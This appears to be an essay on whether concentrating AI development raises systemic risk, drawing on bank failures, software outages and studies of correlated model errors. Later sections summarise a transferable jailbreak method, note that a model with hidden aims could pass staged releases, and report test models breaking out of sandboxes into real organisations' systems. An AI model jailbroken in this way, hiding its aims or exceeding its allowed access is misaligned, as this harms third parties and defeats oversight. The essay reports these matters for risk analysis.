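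Real networks have many banks and more complicated debts, but they behave similarly. Gai and Kapadia showed in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010) that banks with more links to one another are less likely to start a chain of failures, because each lender bears a smaller part of any loss. When a chain starts, though, it can reach almost every bank. Calef describes a related proof by Acemoglu and colleagues that a highly connected system absorbs small shocks but spreads large ones.

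Calef tested the effect of such links on about 19,700 banks in 69 countries from 1995 to 2014. Heavy lending between banks was associated with fewer systemic crises when the system was either very concentrated or very fragmented. That may mean most shocks in those years were small enough to absorb. The sample contained only 30 crises, too few to show much about how the very largest shocks spread.

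Diversification has the same effect even if banks don't lend to each other. If each bank in the example had put half its money into each set of loans, the table would be identical. In Wagner's model, which Leroy and Lucotte use to explain their results, a bank that spreads its investments across the whole market becomes safer but also more like every other bank that does so. Beale and colleagues explain in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) that the safest investments for each bank may not be the safest for the system. A regulator might therefore want banks to diversify in different directions, even if that makes some of them individually riskier.

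Di Vittorio, Li and Yun of the International Monetary Fund found a similar conflict when they simulated bank mergers in the Eastern Caribbean. A typical local bank could protect itself better by merging with banks on other islands, because borrowers on different islands face different risks. But the mergers would also make the region's banking sector more lopsided, which might raise systemic risk.

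### Banks that governments won't let fail

In September 1984 an American bank regulator told Congress that some banks were too big to fail. The hearing, to which Dymski traces the phrase, concerned Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank. Its depositors had been withdrawing their money since April. Governments were rescuing large banks long before then. In 1921 the Dutch finance minister rescued the country's second-largest bank with emergency credit, new capital and guarantees, while officials let the ninth-largest, which had lent to many of the same bankrupt borrowers, close in an orderly way.

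Baron and colleagues looked for this pattern in every crisis in their data. They found 262 banks among the top twenty in their countries that had nearly failed, usually because their shares had lost at least 90% of their value.

| What happened to banks close to failure | Five largest | 6th to 20th largest |
|---|---|---|
| Government saved the bank | 64% | 13% |
| Bank survived | 78% | 26% |
| All creditors avoided losses | 90% | 59% |

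Without government rescues, about 14% of the largest banks and 13% of the others would have survived, assuming nothing else changed. The rescues therefore seem to explain most of the large banks' higher survival rate. Only four top-five banks across the 17 countries have failed outright in about 150 years.

The United States treated two banks differently in the 2008 financial crisis. In September, regulators seized Washington Mutual, the country's sixth-largest bank, and sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. Some of Washington Mutual's lenders lost their money. Two months later, the government guaranteed $300 billion of troubled assets at Citigroup, the largest bank, and gave it $20 billion in new capital on top of earlier help.

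Citigroup also shows why it is hard to call any bank a survivor. Zingales (2024), in *Discussion of Survival of the Biggest*, traces it back to National City Bank, one of the largest American banks in 1868, through a 1955 merger, two name changes and a 1998 merger. A bank can keep its place in the rankings while its owners and business change almost completely. This weakens claims about how long large banks last more than it weakens the evidence about rescues, which concerns particular banks in particular crises.

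Lenders who expect a large bank to be rescued have less reason to check what it is doing or to charge it more for taking risks. When a bank's shares lost at least 90% of their value, depositors withdrew about 13% of their money on average from the five largest banks and 24% from smaller ones. Many depositors probably assumed that the government would protect them, though large banks may simply have more loyal customers. Rescues make large failures rarer at the time but may make the next crisis worse.

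Crises also make banking more concentrated, because small banks fail or sell themselves to big ones. The aftermath of crises accounts for about 40% of the long-run rise in the five largest banks' share of assets.

### Capital surcharges and resolution plans

After 2008, regulators tried to make the largest banks both less likely to fail and easier to close. About thirty globally important banks must now hold extra capital, and the requirement is higher for those whose failure would do more damage. They must also write resolution plans, which explain how the authorities could wind them down or restructure them without public money, with shareholders and bondholders taking the losses.

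The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the rules internationally, judged in its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) that banks had become more resilient and easier to resolve, but that gaps remained. The crisis at Credit Suisse, one of the thirty banks, tested the reforms in 2023.

Credit Suisse had lost money and customers after a series of scandals. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss authorities said the bank met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion Swiss francs. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and backed large emergency loans from the central bank. UBS later gave up the guarantee without using it. The authorities had prepared a resolution plan but decided a takeover was less risky for the financial system.

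The surcharge didn't prevent the failure, because depositors left a bank that still had capital. It may have reduced the cost to taxpayers, because more of investors' money was available to absorb losses first. Bondholders lost about 16 billion francs. The resolution plan is harder to defend. It was meant to give governments an alternative to rescues and forced mergers, but the Swiss government chose a forced merger with public guarantees.

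Switzerland ended up with one giant bank instead of two. UBS's assets at the end of 2023 were nearly twice the size of the Swiss economy, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to take it over if it gets into trouble. In Beck and colleagues' data, Switzerland was a concentrated system with no crisis.

Extra capital also does little to make banks' investments less alike, because a surcharge based mainly on a bank's size and importance leaves several banks free to make the same bet. Calef describes a proposal by the economist Viral Acharya to base capital requirements on how closely banks' investments move together. That would target the last row of the table of shared losses, where both banks fail, while an ordinary capital requirement targets the first row.

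### What carries over to AI

Some of these findings concern firms and governments in general, so they probably apply to AI developers too. The number of firms is a poor measure of how hard they compete. A firm that never fails may have had protection rather than good habits. A crisis can also cause unplanned consolidation. After a serious accident, a government might hand a failed developer's models and staff to its strongest rival, as Switzerland did with Credit Suisse.

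Diversification, the main benefit of large banks, applies poorly to AI developers. A bank with a million borrowers is safer than one with a thousand because most borrowers default for unrelated reasons, so the losses average out. A developer with a million customers gives them all the same model, so a flaw in it reaches everyone. If Beck and colleagues are right that concentration helps mainly through diversification, their result provides little support for consolidating AI development.

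Deposit runs have no exact counterpart in AI development either. A bank can fail just because depositors expect it to, since it has lent out their money and can't repay everyone at once. An AI developer that loses its customers may go bankrupt, but its model doesn't become more dangerous because they left. Developers also owe each other far less money than banks do. Models of how losses spread from bank to bank are therefore little help in judging whether one developer's failure would set off another's, although several developers might still fail together if their AI models share a flaw.

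Governments can bail out a bank because its losses are financial. Swiss authorities arranged Credit Suisse's rescue over a weekend, and its branches opened on Monday. Money can't recall stolen model weights or a pathogen made with a model's help. The economies in Baron and colleagues' data also recovered eventually, even after the worst crises, so the banking comparison probably understates how much more harm a very large AI failure could do than a small one.

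A developer can't count on being rescued from a catastrophe that nobody can undo, so it has less reason to gamble than a large bank does. But its shareholders can lose only what they invested, no matter how much damage the company does to others. The developer might also expect lenient treatment from a government that relies on its models, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggested.

Regulators can set a capital requirement because a bank's losses and the capital that absorbs them are both sums of money. If 8% wasn't enough last time, they can raise it to 10%. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI system is to escaping its developer's control. Perplexity, the measure in OpenAI's proposal for common limits, tracks a model's capability, not its developer's remaining safety margin. A surcharge on the largest AI developers would have to be based on something cruder, such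 as computing power or number of users, and regulators would have no record of past systemic failures to help them set its size.

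## What do failures of widely shared software and cloud services show?

Software companies are more like AI developers than banks are in that they give every customer the same product, so a single mistake can reach all of them within minutes. After a large outage, they tend to publish a detailed account of what went wrong, and the table draws mostly on these.

| What failed | Who relied on it | Known harm | How long it lasted |
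|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | About 33,000 organisations | Up to 18,000 downloaded a bad update; attackers broke into about 100 | Nine months before anyone noticed |
| XZ Utils, March 2024 | Potentially most Linux servers | Almost none | Caught before wide release |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Its customers with Windows machines | About 8.5 million machines crashed | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, ten days to get 99% of machines back |
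| AWS, October 2025 | Customers of its Northern Virginia data centres, and some elsewhere | Many services down or slow; no public count | 14.5 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | All its customers | Most core traffic stopped | About three hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | All its customers | Customers with 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic hit | 25 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 3 million downloads a day | Over 40,000 downloads of a bad version | 40 minutes |
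| PHP, October 2026 | Nearly 70% of websites | Owners took hundreds of sites offline; no count of break-ins | Fix available within about a day |

How widely software is used doesn't closely match how much harm its failures cause. The incidents involving PHP and XZ Utils, the two components with the widest reach, did less damage, as far as is known, than CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed fewer than one in a hundred Windows machines.

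### One faulty file

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent its Windows customers a small file to help detect new kinds of attack. The file made the software compare 21 pieces of information, but another part of the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed.

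CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company's several layers of checks all missed the mismatch, which had existed since February. In every earlier test and release, the 21st item could match anything, so the software never had to read it. A separate tool that checked new files assumed there would be 21 items, and it approved the file.

CrowdStrike had a corrected file in place by 05:27, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay on long enough to receive it, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by 05:27, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The number of machines affected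 would have been a poor predictor of this disruption. For AI too, a developer's share of users may matter less than which organisations those users are.

### Outages in the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 to interference between two copies of a program that keeps a database service's internet addresses up to date. AWS ran three copies in separate places so that the work could continue if one failed. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the service with no addresses.

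Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but problems continued for almost twelve more. The system that starts new virtual servers had such a large backlog that attempts to clear it timed out and rejoined the queue, and AWS had no established procedure for fixing that. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a database change on 18 November doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning model that detects bots. Cloudflare copied the file to every machine in its network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, coincidentally went down at the same time.

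Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had a similar outage while protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). It introduced the main change gradually, and that change did not cause the outage. It then turned off an internal testing tool through a system that changes every server within seconds, which triggered an old bug and caused the outage.

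Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software during both outages. In November, the newer version returned error pages, while the older one kept traffic moving but misclassified people as bots. The December bug was only in the older version. Because Cloudflare was running both versions, neither bug did its full damage. A company can therefore get some of the benefit of diversity without having a competitor.

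### Attackers inside a supplier

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Attackers hid malicious code in the Orion updates that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that about 33,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers used Orion. The security company FireEye exposed the attack in December 2020 after finding intruders in its own network. FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement* (2021) described the attackers as likely Russian.

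SolarWinds later estimated that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded a bad update but that attackers had used it to break into fewer than 100. SecurityWeek reports that the US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The government's figure may be higher partly because some of the campaign's victims didn't use SolarWinds.

So about one in 180 recipients was a victim. Some of the others had never installed the update, or had installed it on a server with no internet access. But the attackers also left most of the vulnerable customers alone because they wanted secrets from a few valuable targets, and this limited the harm more than anything SolarWinds did. Senator Mark Warner pointed out that they could have carried out "far more destructive operations if they wanted to" (quoted by The Washington Times (2021)).

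XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many Linux systems include it. One volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the volunteer's trust, then added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The software engineer Andres Freund found it after noticing that failed remote logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). By then, the compromised versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux.

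Those test releases gave Freund time to notice the backdoor, but luck played a large part. Supporters of consolidation tend to assume that the more people rely on a product, the more care its maker can take. XZ Utils shows that a product can become indispensable without anyone paying to protect it. It is a poor guide to how careful a sole frontier developer would be, though, because that developer would have thousands of staff.

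### A steady stream of small compromises

Programmers build much of their software from other people's packages, which they download from public registries. PyPI, the main registry for the Python language, holds hundreds of thousands of projects with separate maintainers. Few industries are more fragmented, and attackers regularly compromise individual projects. In December 2024, for example, PyPI analysed an attack on Ultralytics, a package for image recognition.

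In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, which lets programs use models from many AI developers through a single interface. They uploaded two versions that stole passwords and cloud account keys. The package repository PyPI quarantined these versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In that time they were downloaded more than 40,000 times, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). Some reports put the period at more than five hours, which is how far back LiteLLM told users to check. Five hours of downloads at the package's normal rate would total about 625,000.

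PyPI acted quickly because someone noticed the malware quickly, again by luck. Trend Micro explains that a bug made the malware copy itself endlessly until it crashed a machine.

The attack was one of a series. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the compromises of LiteLLM and another package, telnyx, to Trivy, a tool that projects use to scan their code for security flaws. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that the same group had been moving from project to project since late February, using passwords it had stolen along the way. An attacker therefore has to beat far fewer independent defences than there are projects on PyPI.

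These small failures support one part of the case for centralisation. Thousands of separate maintainers publish on PyPI, but one organisation can remove any package, and it contained this attack within an hour. A regulator with the power to withdraw any developer's model could contain failures in a similar way without reducing the number of developers.

### Autumn 2026

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress and a large share of the web. On 21 October its maintainers released an emergency fix for two flaws that let attackers take over a website's server. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws with OpenAI's technology. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that every version from the past decade had at least one of them. Governments and companies took sites offline while they waited for the fix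 or installed it, and attackers tried to exploit the flaws within hours.

The owner of each site had to install the fix, and many sites were running versions of PHP that its maintainers no longer update (Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). Cloudflare had added filters against the attack by 03:02 UTC, which helped protect customers who hadn't yet updated. A year earlier, changes that Cloudflare made for everyone at once had caused two outages.

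*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists a run of failures at large organisations the following month. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had problems on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November.

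The government and the companies found no evidence of a link between the failures or of a cyberattack, although seven failures in seven days resemble a common-cause failure, in which several organisations fail together because they share a flaw or a supplier. Their explanations also differed. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

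Unrelated events also cluster more than people expect. If outages this newsworthy happened independently, at an average rate of two a week (chosen only for illustration), about one year in five would include a week with seven or more.

The PHP flaws may have caused one of the seven indirectly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's network went down because some systems didn't restart properly after staff patched them. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, a flaw in shared software can cause outages even where no attacker exploits it, because everyone who uses the software has to patch it in a hurry at the same time.

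### Do large providers fail less often?

Supporters of large providers can point to Cloudflare's record. Cloudflare called its November 2025 outage its worst since 2019, and the only one in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic. That outage lasted three hours, which averages half an hour a year over six years. Few small companies running their own servers could match that.

But the figure leaves out every smaller outage, and nobody has comparable figures for small companies, whose failures rarely make the news. Even the large providers' records are incomplete. AWS promises a public report only when a failure is broad and serious. Its reports show that the database service at the centre of the 2025 outage also failed in the same region in September 2015, affecting Netflix and other customers (Darrow, 2015, *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers*), but they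 don't show how many smaller failures happened in between.

Large providers plausibly fail less often per user, because they have engineers on duty at all hours and spare data centres, which most small companies can't afford. But this is untested. A fair comparison would need the hours of service each user lost in a year, for both large and small providers. Even if large providers are more reliable, everyone isn't necessarily better off. If a thousand shops each lose ten hours a year at different times, their customers can go to another shop. If all thousand lose the same three hours, each shop has less downtime, but customers can't use any of them during those hours.

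### The monoculture argument

A farmer who plants a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to a single disease. In 2003, the security expert Dan Geer and six co-authors applied this idea to computers in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Almost every desktop computer ran Microsoft Windows, so a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) that could infect one could infect nearly all. Geer and his co-authors proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry.

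They also argued that Microsoft tied its products closely together to keep customers from leaving, which made the products more complicated and added flaws. On that view, a monopoly makes failures more frequent as well as larger.

Geer's employer, a consulting firm that worked for Microsoft, dismissed him soon after the paper came out. Critics noted that a trade group representing several of Microsoft's rivals had published it. They also made stronger arguments. An organisation that runs two operating systems has to fix the flaws in both and pay for staff who understand both. Running two systems can also make a break-in easier by creating weakest-link risk inside the organisation, because an attacker who wants a secret stored on both has to defeat only the weaker one.

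Fred Schneider and Ken Birman added in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the potato comparison oversimplifies. Experts can configure a standard system well once and copy the result everywhere. Computers can also rearrange a program's memory at random, so that an attack that works on one copy fails on the next. Schneider and Birman concluded that a monoculture combined with this kind of automatic variation is a sensible defence.

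The recent incidents support both sides. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that the faulty file didn't affect Linux or Mac computers, so organisations with a mixture of systems kept some of their machines working. On the other hand, many SolarWinds customers downloaded the same software but escaped because they had set up their networks differently. Diversity helps most against accidents and indiscriminate attacks, and much less against a patient attacker looking for one way in.

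Random rearrangement has no good equivalent for AI models yet. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one copy will usually work on the others.

### Staged updates

A company can limit the reach of a mistake by sending each update to a few customers first and stopping if something breaks. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since introduced staged releases for this type of update and given customers more control over when they receive them.

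Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it didn't do the same for changes to settings, which reached 90% of its servers within seconds. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare blamed both outages on this difference and promised to release changes to settings in stages by the end of March 2026. It had planned similar protection after the November outage but hadn't finished it when the December outage began.

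The drawback of staging is delay. Both of Cloudflare's outages began with attempts to keep up with bots or attackers, and a filter that takes a day to reach every customer leaves some of them exposed in the meantime. Customers face the same tradeoff when they decide how soon to update. Those who had kept LiteLLM at an older version were safe in March, but a website owner who waited a few days to install the PHP fix in October was in danger. Waiting is becoming riskier because AI models can now turn fixes into attacks, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed.

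Staging also works only if the fault appears early. SolarWinds' bad updates caused no visible trouble for months, and Microsoft's defect went unnoticed from summer until November.

Attackers who corrupt an update require a different defence. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate passwords, and compares the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way to go undetected. An AI developer couldn't easily copy this method, because training a frontier model three times would triple its largest expense, and the three sets of weights would normally differ even without tampering.

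### Backups and second suppliers

During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, although the copies lagged behind the originals. Some backups failed because of dependencies that few people knew about. Customers of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, lost one way of logging in worldwide for about an hour and a half because Redshift checked their identities in Northern Virginia. Akamai, which sells competing services, points out that some companies' emergency plans relied on AWS controls that had stopped working.

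Many of Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem. They couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare tool that was also down. Some companies improvised workarounds, and Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions they should ask afterwards, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices and whether temporary fixes had become permanent.

A second supplier avoids such links only if it is really separate. A company that uses LiteLLM to switch between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is safer if either developer fails, but it always depends on LiteLLM. Two AI developers may also rent from the same cloud company.

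None of these companies has published what a second supplier costs, but the spare capacity needed can be calculated. If a customer splits its work equally among n suppliers and wants to survive the loss of any one, the rest must be able to handle all the work, so it needs n/(n − 1) times its normal capacity. That is 100% extra with two suppliers, 50% with three and 25% with five. Each additional supplier reduces the spare capacity needed but adds another contract and another system to learn.

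The same arithmetic applies to the whole AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 40% as much computing power as the other four leading American developers combined. If OpenAI failed, those four would need about 40% more computing power to replace all its work. They could free up some of it by pausing their own training. If there were only one developer and it failed, its customers would have no other developer to switch to.

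### Which AI failures would look like this

A bad update to a popular model is the closest match. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It had first tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, although some expert testers had thought something was off. Staged releases like this catch crashes much more reliably than faults that users enjoy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days of releasing it.

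Withdrawing a faulty model is easier than repairing the damage from CrowdStrike's update, because most models run in data centres, so nobody has to fix users' own machines. But the model's work is harder to undo, since any insecure code it wrote over a week, for example, stays in customers' products after the developer restores the old version.

Long outages are also possible. The US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, far longer than any cloud outage in the table. Customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, but if there had been only one developer, they would have had only its older models, and only if the government had allowed those.

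Cloudflare's plan to reduce outages would be dangerous if an AI developer copied it without thinking. When a filter breaks, Cloudflare now intends to let traffic through by default, because a few unwanted bots do less harm than a website that is down. A developer whose safety monitor breaks should usually do the opposite and stop the model, even if that causes an outage, but this becomes harder as more customers depend on that one model.

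Staged releases and rollbacks protect much less well against the gravest AI failures than against a software crash. A software bug doesn't change its behavior to avoid detection, and restoring the old file ends the failure. A model with hidden aims could behave well through every stage of a release, much as the attackers in the SolarWinds and XZ Utils cases tried to avoid notice, and nobody can send a fix to stolen weights. Staging also assumes that a fault will do little harm in the first small group. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test, before any release to customers.

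## Would several AI developers fail independently?

If five AI developers each have a 10% chance of failing in a given generation, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in that generation is 0.001%. But AI developers hire one another's staff, rent from the same cloud companies and train their models in similar ways. They could therefore suffer a common-cause failure, as airlines and hospitals did when CrowdStrike sent them the same faulty file.

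Suppose half of each developer's 10% risk comes from a shared cause, which has a 5% chance of occurring and would make all five fail. If it doesn't occur, each developer has an independent 5.3% chance of failing, which keeps its total risk at 10% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053). Engineers who assess nuclear reactors split risks the same way to work out how much protection a backup pump adds.

The chance that all five fail is now just over 5%, about 5,000 times higher than before. The chance that at least one fails drops from 41% to 27.5%, because more failures happen together. The next table adds the shared cause to the earlier comparison of different kinds of harm.

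| How harm depends on failures | Average harm if failures are independent | Average harm if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Full harm only if all five fail | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| Rises with the cube of the share failing | 0.93% | 5.3% |
| Rises with the square | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Proportional | 10% | 10% |
| Rises with the square root | 20% | 15.5% |
| Full harm if any one fails | 41% | 27.5% |

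As before, one developer is better than five if its own chance of failing is below the figure in the table. The highest break-even point is now 5.5 times the lowest, down from about 40,000 times. With squared harm, a single developer has to be only 1.6 times safer than each of the five, instead of 3.6 times.

Shared causes of failure weaken the cases both for and against consolidation. If alignment is so hard that all five developers would get it wrong for the same reason, extra developers mean more draws from Scher's urn but add little to either the danger or the chance that one of them gets alignment right.

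### How many developers five are worth

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent developers would give the same spread of losses as N connected ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two developers' failures. It is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail in the same generations. With five developers and r = 0.5, the effective number of independent developers is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7.

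The formula works because correlation makes the share of developers that fail vary more from one generation to the next. For N independent developers, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/N, where p is each developer's chance of failing. A correlation of r between developers' failures multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)r, which has the same effect as having fewer developers. In the shared-cause example, r is about 0.47, so the effective number of developers is 1.73. Using 1.73 as the number of developers in the earlier formula for squared harm gives 0.01 + 0.09/1.73, the 6.2% in the table.

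At r = 0.5, ten developers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two. Halving r to 0.25 makes the original five equivalent to 2.5, so making developers less alike can help more than adding developers. But the formula only covers pairs, so it can't distinguish one cause that disables all five developers from several causes that each disable two.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

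Nobody has measured r for serious failures, but researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022), which set out the idea behind much of this work, tested whether decision systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Systems trained on the same data reliably did. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended a lot on how developers had adapted the model to each task.

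Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models fail independently. They took more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, for pairs of models, looked at the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Pairs giving the same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
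| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had made them. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company had the larger effect, adding 6.6 points compared with 5 for accuracy. By this measure, dividing AI development among several companies adds some variety, but less than the number of companies suggests.

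The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. The formula's r describes how often they fail together, so setting r = 0.6 would be a mistake. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they both fail on about ten questions and might give the same wrong answer to six. If they fail on the same 100 questions, they might give the same wrong answer to 60. Agreement is 60% in both cases, but r is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

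Models tend to fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it examined got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Even if each model had missed four-fifths of the questions at random, all 37 would have missed only about three in common. Differences in difficulty between questions explain part of the overlap. Some questions were also flawed, so some of the shared failures may be marking errors.

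A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring joint failure. Each of 20 employers used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If every employer had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because all 20 would have interviewed the same people.

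The 20 employers shut out as many applicants as five or six employers ranking at random would have. That probably understates the models' independence, because some applicants were a bad fit for the job and every employer should have rejected them. The simulation shows that having several models helps considerably, though much less than full independence would.

The study tested models from 2025 or earlier on exam questions and CVs, and an error on an exam is very different from losing control of a model. But if more accurate models do make more similar mistakes, today's frontier models may be more alike than the ones in the study.

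### Attacks and blind spots that carry over

An attacker who finds a weakness in one developer's model may be able to use it against other developers' models. Zou and colleagues demonstrated this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used small open-weight models to search automatically for strings of apparent gibberish that made the models comply with harmful requests. They then tried these strings on commercial models they couldn't inspect. When they tried several strings per request, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 complied with nearly nine in ten requests and Google's PaLM 2 with about two-thirds, but Anthropic's Claude 2 complied with only about one in fifty.

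All of these models are long obsolete, but the size of the gap is informative. The strings may have worked well on GPT-3.5 because the makers of Vicuna, one of the small models, had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. When one developer trains on another's output, it may copy weaknesses along with abilities. Similar training can also give models similar internal representations of text, and Kim and colleagues cite research that translated one model's representations into another's.

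Shared blind spots are a particular problem when one AI checks another's work, as Naam hopes rival AIs will do. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge overrated every model less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that such a joint failure looks like success to anyone watching, since several AIs have checked the work and all agree. A regulator who used one developer's model to audit another's would have the same problem.

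### One tester, four developers

In the summer of 2026, four of the five American frontier developers admitted that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden text.

| Who ran the test | Developer | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
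|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's own systems | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers |
| Irregular | Anthropic | Tester had left the connection open | Four incidents, one affecting 15 outside systems |
| Irregular | OpenAI | Same | Broke into a real website |
| Irregular | Meta | Same | Broke into one organisation |
| Irregular | Google | Same | Broke into three companies |
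| AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI allowed access on purpose | 19 actions outside the rules, with no known harm |

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, ran the tests behind four of the six rows. The Next Web (2026) describes it as a three-year-old start-up, valued at $450 million, that every major developer relies on to find out how well its models can hack. Developers had switched off some safeguards for these tests to see what their models could do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models were told they had no internet access when they did.

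Irregular also mistakenly used a real company's name in a test about a dishonest employee. Its staff had invented a company and checked that no real one had the same name, but they missed a little-known website that used it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that different customers' models attacked this site. Anthropic reported such an attack by its Claude Opus 4.7 model, and OpenAI (2026) reported one by its own models. Models from rival developers therefore seem to have broken into the same company because their shared supplier had accidentally used its name.

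Irregular traces all of its customers' disclosures to that one test. This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which its first three incidents happened in three different tests. The open connection was a shared cause of more of the incidents than the name was.

If each of the five developers had independently had a 10% chance of such an incident, at least four would have had one about once in 2,200 generations. The 10% is still invented, but independence would be a poor explanation at any plausible figure, and Irregular's mistake is an obvious alternative.

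Merging the developers wouldn't have removed this cause, because the merged company could have hired Irregular too. Choosing between one tester and several involves a similar tradeoff to choosing between one developer and several, but it concerns the developers' suppliers.

A shared supplier can also fix a problem for everyone at once. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. But nobody noticed the problem for months. The earliest known incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Irregular, fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity even when the test goes as planned.

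OpenAI's accident led to the discovery. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found six runs in which Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026).

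Google took much longer. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, but the public learned of Google's incidents only in September. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) adds that Google didn't think the incidents required public disclosure. Incidents at different developers can therefore have a common cause even when the developers don't share what they know about it. A merger would do more to improve that sharing than to remove the common cause.

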